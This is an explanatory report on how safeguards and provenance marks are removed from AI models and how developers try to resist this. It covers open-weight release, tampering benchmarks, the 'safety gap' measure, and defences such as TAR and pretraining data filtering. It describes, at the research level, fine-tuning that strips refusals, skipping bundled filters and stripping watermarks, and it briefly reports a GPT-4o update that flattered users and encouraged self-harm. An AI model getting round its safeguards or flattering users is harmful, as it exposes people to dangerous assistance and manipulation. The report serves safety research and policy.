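# Removing Safeguards and Provenance Marks from AI Systems, and the Cooperation Needed to Counter It

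## Safeguards and provenance marks, and who can remove them

AI developers build protections into their products to make misuse harder. Some are safeguards, which are measures meant to keep people from using a model for harm, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others concern provenance, which is information about where a piece of content or a model came from and how it has been changed. A hidden signal in a picture showing that software made it is a provenance mark. People who hold a copy of the model or the picture can often remove these protections. How easily they can do so, and whether anyone will notice, depends a good deal on what they hold.

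A typical case is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, a model that makes and edits images from written instructions. It is available on Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes AI models, where users downloaded it about 223,000 times in one month. Before release, the company filtered pornography and known child sexual abuse material out of the training images. It then trained the model further to resist requests for sexual images of children, or of real people who had not agreed to them. An image model can refuse such a request by ignoring the instruction, cropping the picture or obscuring the offending part. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that outside testers looked for these responses when they tried such requests on the FLUX.2 models. The download also includes filters that check both the instruction and the resulting image, and example code that puts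 a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can find, into the pixels. The licence forbids unlawful uses and requires anyone running the model to use the filters or have a person review the images.

Now a stranger accepts the licence, gives some contact details and downloads the files. The model then runs on the stranger's own computer, and the company sees neither the instructions nor the images. The stranger can run the model from a program that has no filter and adds no watermark. The resistance that the company trained into the model remains, and removing it takes more work because the stranger has to change the model itself.

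Customers who use the related FLUX.2 Pro through the company's service do not receive a copy of the model. The company filters their requests on its own machines and adds a signed record to each image using C2PA, the industry standard for recording a media file's origin and edits. Customers can still strip that record because they have a copy of the image.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model of this sort is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion of them. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with what the trainers wanted and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a language model to write up medical notes. Developers also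 use fine-tuning to make a model refuse requests, and other people can use it to undo this. Researchers use the term "tampering" for changes to the parameters or internal signals that weaken a model's safeguards.

Who can tamper with a model depends on how its developer releases it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of release options, starting with models that nobody outside the company can use. Further along, customers can use the model through an app, send it requests from their own software, or even fine-tune it, but always through a service that the developer or a partner controls. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models open source, which is usually wrong because most developers publish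 the parameters without the training data and code.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year. Running one does not require a data centre. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, works on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory and comes with a base version meant for fine-tuning. Because the model is designed to be easy to modify, its safeguards are also easier to remove.

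### Four kinds of protection

Refusal training sits inside the parameters. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests while the underlying knowledge stays in place, and this is its weakness: as *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains, a small fine-tuning run can strip out the refusals because the capabilities are still there. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers who tested 21 popular open-weight language models could tamper with every one. (Data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of training, works differently. A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge to unlock, though someone can still try to teach it.)

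A developer's safety figures may cover abusive prompts but not fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try about 3,800 abusive prompts on its FLUX.2 models and on competing open-weight image models. The FLUX.2 models showed less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the competing models. This is a good result for prompts, but the company says the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs, which may well be right, but it has not measured this.

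Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an output before the user sees it. The operator of a closed model can block individual answers, keep records, look for patterns of abuse across many requests, and close accounts.

Provenance marks travel with the output and help a viewer or a platform recognise it later as AI-made, but they do not stop anyone from making it. A C2PA record is metadata stored in the file along with the picture or sound. A watermark is in the content itself, perhaps as a faint pattern across the pixels or, in text, as a slight bias in the choice of words. A person needs only the file, not the model, to remove either one.

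The remaining protection is information identifying the model: its licence, its documentation and its lineage, meaning which earlier model it derives from and how that model was changed. Hugging Face lists 19 fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2 dev, 5 compressed ones and 16 adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Such a list helps people trace a problem to its origin, but it covers only what is on that site. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for recovering this information when it is missing. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the parameters alone and built statistical tests of whether two models came from separate training runs.

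Licences differ widely in what they require. The licence for FLUX.2 dev makes filters or manual review a condition of use. The documentation for a smaller model in the same family, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists uses the company does not want, including harassment and non-consensual intimate images. It then states that nothing in the document restricts or modifies the model's licence, which is Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. The list of unwanted uses is therefore not part of the licence terms.

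| Protection | Who holds the copy | Who can remove it | Can others notice? | Can anyone undo the removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, closed model | The developer or a partner | Customers with fine-tuning access, in their own version on the provider's machines | Often. The provider can inspect training data and outputs, though customers may disguise the data | Yes. The provider can shut down the altered version |
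| Refusal training, open-weight model | Everyone who has downloaded it | Any of them with the skill to modify a model | Only if the person shares the altered model or its outputs | Not for copies already in circulation |
| Filters, closed model | The developer or a partner | Only the operator. Customers can try to get past the filters but cannot switch them off | Yes, by the operator | Yes, for all users at once |
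| Filters, open-weight model | Everyone who runs the model | Whoever runs it, by leaving the filters out | Rarely, on a private computer | Only the person running the model can put them back |
| Provenance marks on output | Everyone who has the file | Anyone who has the file, sometimes without meaning to | Hard to tell, since an unmarked file may never have had a mark | Only with the marked original or a separate record of it |
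| Identifying information about the model | Everyone who has downloaded the model, and the sites that host it | Anyone who shares the model under another name or without its documents | Sometimes, by comparing parameters | A host can correct or take down its page. Other copies stay as they are |

### Why users can leave filters out

Anyone running a downloadable model can disable a filter that ships with it. The filter is stored separately from the model's parameters, and an ordinary program passes material between them. On a closed service, that program runs on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, it runs on the user's computer, where the user can change it to skip the filter and the model will still work. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and for this reason they leave output filters off their list of safeguards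 with special relevance to open-weight models. A watermark has the same weakness when separate code adds it after the model has made the image.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives developers good reasons to include filters anyway. Filters protect users from unintended harm, stop people who lack the skill or interest to get around them, and give other companies a ready-made part to build into their products. The last reason matters because the developer of an open-weight model releases a component rather than a finished service. OpenAI, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), told businesses building on its two open-weight language models that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in the company's hosted products.

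Black Forest Labs claims that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the weaknesses remaining in its FLUX.2 models. Cinder's tests support this for operators who use moderation. Black Forest Labs also reserves the right to approach known operators of FLUX.2 dev at random and check that they have filters or human review. These checks give legitimate businesses a reason to comply, but they do very little about people the company doesn't know are using the model.

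### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way. It acknowledged at release that if attackers fine-tuned the model to get past its refusals, the company could not add protections or revoke access.

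A downloaded model is a file on someone else's disk, which the developer can't access. A patch for an open-weight model is therefore a second model that people can choose to download. A business that wants a safer product probably will, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it and share it.

Taking down a model's download page still helps. Bengio and colleagues consider removal by a host a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also expects a halt to downloads to slow the spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. Both measures work better when taken early, but neither removes copies that people already have. Testing before release is therefore very important, because a dangerous ability discovered six months later is already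 widely available.

If a closed model's weights were stolen, the thieves could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not get the copies back. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Safeguards can be removed from both open and closed models, but removal takes far fewer resources, and is irreversible, when the parameters are public, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) interprets the same experiments differently. It argues that restricting open-weight models doesn't fix the deeper weakness, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, and researchers have used that access to remove safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, because a company that sells fine-tuning can examine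 the customer's examples, refuse the job, and delete the altered model if it turns out badly. Some customers will still get through, since spotting disguised harmful training data remains an unsolved problem, as Casper and colleagues note.

### Malicious, accidental and legitimate removal

The simple case is malicious removal, in which a person strips out refusals or deletes the mark from a fake photograph to hurt or deceive somebody. Other people remove safeguards without meaning harm, and some do it without knowing.

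Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can also weaken its refusals by accident, according to research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the parameters that hold the refusals, while the new examples don't reward the model for continuing to refuse. A company could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by training it on the company's own customer-service records, and it would not find out unless it tested the safeguards afterward.

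Casper and colleagues list two kinds of compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety: storing each parameter with less precision and cutting some parts out altogether. Engineers use these methods to fit a model onto a smaller machine. Compression lets the smaller gpt-oss model run in 16 gigabytes of memory, for example. Provenance marks can also be lost unintentionally, for instance when a website re-saves an uploaded picture and drops the metadata.

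Some people remove safeguards for good reason. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned internal copies of the model as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous they could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. It concluded that even these copies stayed below the level its safety policy calls "High" capability, and it did not release them. Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such a test before release. Without one, a developer can only guess how its model would behave with the safeguards removed.

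Privacy is also a legitimate reason. File metadata can include the time and place of a photograph, and a person who clears it to hide a home address may also delete a provenance record. People who run a model on their own computer may want to keep patient files or legal papers away from an outside company. Running the model locally removes the developer's monitoring, even when the user leaves the model's refusals intact.

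The technical change can be identical in all of these cases, and an altered model contains no record of why somebody altered it. Bengio and colleagues observe that once weights are public, it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones. A blanket ban on modification would also affect people who adapt models to languages that the big developers neglect. There is no good count of how many users fall into each group. Michigan Public reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that people run these models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see what they ask.

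## Why safety training can be removed from open-weight models

A language model gets most of its knowledge, including its chemistry, programming and any knowledge of poisons, from pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text across trillions of words. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines such requests fairly reliably. The knowledge remains in the model's parameters, so someone who wants it only has to undo the model's tendency to refuse.

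### What refusal training changes

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each token based on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training, one token at a time. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer and much less after that, a pattern the researchers called shallow safety alignment. They also found that if an answer opens with words like "I cannot", the rest is likely to be safe even when the model has had no safety training. A developer can therefore get good results on safety tests by teaching a model little more than how to start a refusal.

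A model's tendency to continue a response in the same vein may also explain why safety training mainly affects the opening words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once those words are a refusal, the model naturally continues refusing, so training changes little else.

There is also evidence that models drift back toward what they learned first, a tendency that *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. The paper found that models with more safety training returned to their earlier behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction. One proposed cause is that pretraining uses far more data than any later training. If this is right, developers can't fix the problem by adding more refusal training of the same kind.

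*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) traced refusal largely to a small part of a model's internal activity, and later studies reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found the same.

A model with weakened refusals might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. Counting refusals cannot separate these cases. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated them using probes, which are simple detectors that classify requests as harmful or harmless from a model's internal activity. They fitted probes to each of eight chat models, fine-tuned the models on harmless material to produce 138 altered versions, and applied the same probes to those versions without adjusting them.

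In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Yet at the end of the request, the probes still sorted at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

A moment later, however, just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests had moved toward the activity for harmless ones, and in a typical version with weakened refusals the probes missed 39% of the harmful requests. The shift was larger in versions whose refusals had weakened more. So the models still registered that a request was harmful, but this had less influence on how they started to reply.

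A probe shows that information is present but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. The probes did worse on requests from other sources, even in the original models.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar view by repairing models. They describe safety training as routing, which connects a model's existing internal representation of harmful content to a refusal. After harmless fine-tuning had badly damaged the refusals of two models, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful, so the models must have kept their internal representation of it through the fine-tuning.

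Starting every reply with a fixed apology, without changing any parameters, cut the share of harmful requests answered from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama 3.1 and from 86% to 35% in another. The apology contains no knowledge about safety, so these models already had the means to refuse.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can accidentally reduce its refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones does. Later studies have measured when this happens and how severe the loss is.

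How much harmless training data weakens a model's refusals depends on the kind of material. Cao and colleagues trained models on five collections of harmless examples: three of general instructions or coding requests with helpful answers, and two of narrower tasks, school maths problems and medical exam questions. One general collection weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on the seven main models, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. The maths and medical questions mostly had little effect. A Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to outline a plan after training on general instructions, but still refused after training on maths problems.

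A plausible reason is that general instruction examples mostly teach a model how to begin an answer, which is the part that refusal training changed. In every example, the model immediately starts doing what the user asked.

Fine-tuning on maths can still make a model less safe. The same maths problems raised harmful compliance in another model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 points, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which they damaged the safety of a Llama 2 model. Results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data, changing only the random starting conditions, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A company can therefore learn only a limited amount about one fine-tuned version by testing another.

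The damage can be much larger than 22 points. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 0–7% to 60–86%. The worst-affected model, a Llama version, also became less capable, as its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66% to 52%. But one Qwen version went from answering 0% of harmful requests to answering 72%, while its knowledge score fell only from 74% to 71%.

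A company can reduce the problem by choosing its training examples carefully, but this doesn't solve it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how some researchers put most of the blame on the data and others on the shallowness of the original safety training. Both seem to contribute. When Guo and colleagues trained one Llama version on the 100 examples that one method identified as interfering least with safety, it gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% for a random 100. Most companies would not want to offer a model with even the lower rate.

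Adding refusals to the training data doesn't reliably keep a model safe either. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests. The model complied with almost no questions about biological weapons before this training and with 86% afterward. This result is hard to reconcile with the other study, in which ten examples repaired the models. Those ten may have worked because they were all safety examples, whereas here the refusals were mixed with ordinary answers.

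### Why the attacker has the easier task

A developer who wants to protect an open-weight model has to anticipate every change that someone might make to it, because a single change that defeats the safeguard is enough. Whoever finds one can share the altered model with people who could not have made it themselves.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fail to remove its safety training as many times as they like, because each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the original weights and the developer doesn't see the attempts.

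Developers can't test safeguards against every kind of tampering, and safeguards that withstand one kind may fail against another. Even a single kind of fine-tuning can vary in its examples, length, training method and much else, and Casper and colleagues point out that trying all the combinations would take an impractical amount of computing. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal require substantial resources.

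*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) objects that an attack can count as a success after breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the model worse. This difference may well discourage useful work. For open-weight models, however, the stricter standard is close to the real situation, because attackers can choose the conditions. A partial defence can still be worth having if it stops people with little skill or patience, as long as nobody advertises it as more than that.

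### The TamperBench results

Until recently, researchers tested tampering in so many different ways that their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study that the University of Waterloo publicised, put 21 open-weight language models through the same set of tests. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as chat assistants. Five were versions of one Llama model with extra defences against tampering.

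The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering. Two used only harmless text, to imitate an accident, six used harmful examples, and one changed the model's internal signals while it was running. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one that met their limit on lost ability. The result is close to a worst case, which is the right thing to measure when an attacker can keep trying.

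They then gave each altered model a set of harmful requests. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, using a method that agrees well with human judgements. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is.

The limit on lost ability was a 10% relative drop in a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, given before and after tampering. A model that scored 60% before tampering had to score at least 54% afterward.

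Without such a limit the results would be misleading, because heavy training can make a model agree to everything while ruining its abilities. When the researchers ignored the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, the general test score of one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. The limit excludes such models, which would score high on harmfulness but be of little use to a criminal.

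All 21 models, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under their most damaging kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90, though their scores before tampering were quite different. The chat version of Mistral 7B already scored 0.64 before tampering, so there was less safety training to remove.

The smaller models did somewhat better. After malicious tampering, a base Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its relative with 8 billion. This difference is less reassuring than it looks, since the two models refused at about the same rate, 12% and 10%, and the smaller one scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

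The later training that turns a base model into an assistant did not reliably help either. In the Qwen family, tampered assistants were generally a little less harmful than tampered base models, but in the Llama family they were a little more harmful. The Llama assistants seem to have been better than their base models at following instructions, including harmful ones after tampering.

The two harmless kinds of fine-tuning did less damage than the malicious kinds. An undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless tampering and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 average comes from the worst configurations the researchers could find, so a typical accident would probably do less harm.

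Hossain and colleagues ran a few tests on larger models. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and 0.88 under two kinds of tampering, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 under the only kind tested. Smaller models from the same families scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in comparable tests. Size alone did not protect the larger models, but two models are too few to establish how vulnerability changes with size. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, because most of their evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and many open-weight models are now far larger.

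The study's other stated limitation is that it covers only safeguards based on refusal. A model that never learned the dangerous material might do better. The benchmark could test such a model, but the study did not include one.

The exact scores also depend on the scoring program. With a second program, the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering instead of 0.85. The broad pattern stayed the same, so small differences between models matter less than the high scores they all received.

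The general test is an imperfect guide to what a tampered model can still do. When scores on it fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by as much, but scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow this pattern. A model could therefore stay within the limit but lose some of the ability that matters most for biological weapons, or exceed the limit and still have that ability.

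### The safety gap

A convincing answer to a harmful request may still be wrong. The benchmark's harmfulness score rewards detail and confidence but does not check whether the instructions would work. Dombrowski and colleagues addressed this by measuring willingness and knowledge separately and then multiplying them:

usable dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous knowledge × compliance rate

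The safety gap is this figure after somebody removes the safeguards, minus the figure before.

To measure knowledge, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge needed for dangerous work. For each question, the researchers took whichever of the four options the model rated most likely as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse was scored on what it knew. To measure compliance, they asked the model 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks and recorded how often it complied.

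Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its usable capability is 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. Someone then removes its safeguards, and it complies with 95%. Its knowledge hasn't changed, so its accuracy is still 70%, but its usable capability is now 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665, which makes it 19 times as useful to an attacker by this measure. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63.

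The real models behaved much like this. The table shows the biology results for Llama and Qwen models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures and rounded at the end.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Usable capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
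| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
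| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

Accuracy barely changes in any row except the smallest Qwen model's. This is the most direct evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly right, though the increase is not steady. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it already complied with 18% of the dangerous questions before anyone altered it. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it refused so little that fine-tuning had almost nothing to remove, and the training made it worse at answering. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model's safeguards are difficult to remove or that it had almost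 none.

Capability after removal is a better measure of danger than the gap. Among the Llama models, it rises with each increase in size, from 0.33 to 0.68, because the larger models know more. A developer who tested only the finished models would find the smallest and largest almost equally safe, at 0.01 and 0.03, but an attacker who removed the safety training would find the largest about twice as useful as the smallest.

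These figures are rough. Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones in the knowledge test. If it does worse on the dangerous ones, the method overstates the risk. Guessing also inflates the figures, since a model that picked among four options at random and never refused would score 0.25. The fine-tuned models usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, a loss that the multiple-choice test did not show and that was smaller in larger models.

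The study covers only two model families, and Dombrowski and colleagues say more would be needed to show that the pattern is general. All the models had ordinary safety training, which their developers had not designed to survive fine-tuning.

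## Training models to withstand modification

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One way is to simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Another is to filter the training data, which leaves an attacker less to recover. Filtering has had better results so far, though the most detailed results cover only biology.

### Training against simulated tampering

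Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well in its present state, while tamper-resistant training also accounts for how the model would behave after someone fine-tuned it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They used it to keep a model from displaying knowledge related to weapons and to keep it refusing harmful requests.

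The developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not itself need to resist tampering. TAR then adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make this total as small as possible:

α × average of H(attack(θ)) + β × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful the attacked model is. TAR averages H over several kinds of attack because nobody knows which kind a real attacker will choose. R measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost before any attack. The constants α and β weight the two terms, and Tamirisa and colleagues set α to 4 and β to 1 for weapons-related knowledge.

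The definition of harm depends on the purpose. For refusals, H is low if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, H is low if the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text are close to random guesses. Earlier work instead tried to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested that idea, the model learned to disrupt only the beginning of each attack, and the error soon fell again. Rewarding uncertainty eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

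The term R consists of the model's error in predicting ordinary text and the squared distance between its current internal activity on that text and its activity before this training began. The second part discourages changes to how the model handles harmless material.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one version of a model scores 0.9 for harm after an attack and 0.2 for lost ability, for a total of 4 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 3.8. Another version scores 0.3 for harm and 1.0 for lost ability, for a total of 2.2. Training favours the version with the lower total, which here is the less harmful one, even though it has lost five times as much ability.

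One round of training goes like this:

1. The program selects some text on the dangerous subject and a few kinds of attack.
2. For each attack, it copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, usually after several examples.)
3. It measures H on every attacked copy and calculates which small parameter changes would reduce the average.
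4. It measures R on the original model, using ordinary text, and calculates which changes would reduce that.
5. It combines the two sets of changes, weighted by α and β, and applies them to the original model.

Calculating exactly how the original parameters influenced all 64 steps of an attack would take a lot of computation. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters. It then assumes that a change that would make the attacked copy safer would also make the original safer under attack. The program repeats the round 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

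The first results for dangerous knowledge were impressive. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 70.5% of the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy correctly, and the TAR version answered 24%, about what guessing would give. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the TAR version in 28 ways, mostly for 1,000 steps and sometimes for 5,000. Its average score rose only to 31%, while the average for a model protected by the best of four rival methods rose to 57%. The results for chemistry and computer security were similar.

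The defence lowered accuracy on general knowledge outside biology from 67% to 55%. Two of the 28 attacks, both using a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, also got past it. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the defended model still complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the ordinary model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

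### Other tamper-resistant training

Many other defences have followed. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR, and found that twelve mainly try to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. One of these, Vaccine, teaches the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activity, so that the refusals might survive when fine-tuning disturbs it too. VAA disturbs the parameters instead and emphasises the safety examples that the model handles worst. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material toward random noise, which leaves an attacker less to build on.

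The other three defences let an attacker make the model harmful but are designed to make it useless in the process. For any task, a program can calculate the direction in which to change a model's parameters to improve its performance. SEAM trains the model until the direction that improves harmful answers points away from the one that improves ordinary answers, so an attacker who improves the harmful answers should make the ordinary ones worse. CTRAP simulates a single step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error signal.

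Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences share a weakness. Each prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains for a short time, but a real attacker need not stay within those limits once the model is released. TAR's training simulated attacks of 64 steps. The defence withstood far longer attacks in its developers' own tests, but the training gives no reason to expect that it will hold indefinitely.

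### Leaving dangerous material out

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model never learns it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full collection, and the others from versions without material related to biological weapons. Because the models were otherwise built alike, this comparison isolates the effect of the missing material much better than comparing two companies' products would.

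The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% without further checks because they contained too few of them. A small language model then checked the rest and selected which to remove. A stricter version skipped this second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main collection. These inevitably included a lot of harmless science.

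The small language model used only 0.83% as much computing as the training itself, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability outside biology, though they acknowledge that standard tests could miss some effects. But Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and then have to train the model again from the beginning.

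The models' knowledge was hard to measure because a model could answer some test questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the same biology questions as the tests of TAR, and found that always choosing the longest of the four options gave 46% correct answers. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

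The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining. They also withstood fine-tuning on harmless text, which matters to ordinary businesses. Training on encyclopedia text did not bring back any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

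These are the best results for any defence described here, but O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, and a cleverer attack might succeed sooner. Their models were also weak for their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half the original biology questions, and did not turn them into chat assistants. A much larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, or work out more from harmless ones.

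Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write a question about each of 1,000 summaries of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

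This weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could train the model without material on dangerous biology, then connect it to a library of that material only for researchers it trusts. The company couldn't restrict access this way with an open-weight model, because anyone can supply the library.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores slightly. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

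### What a filter can separate

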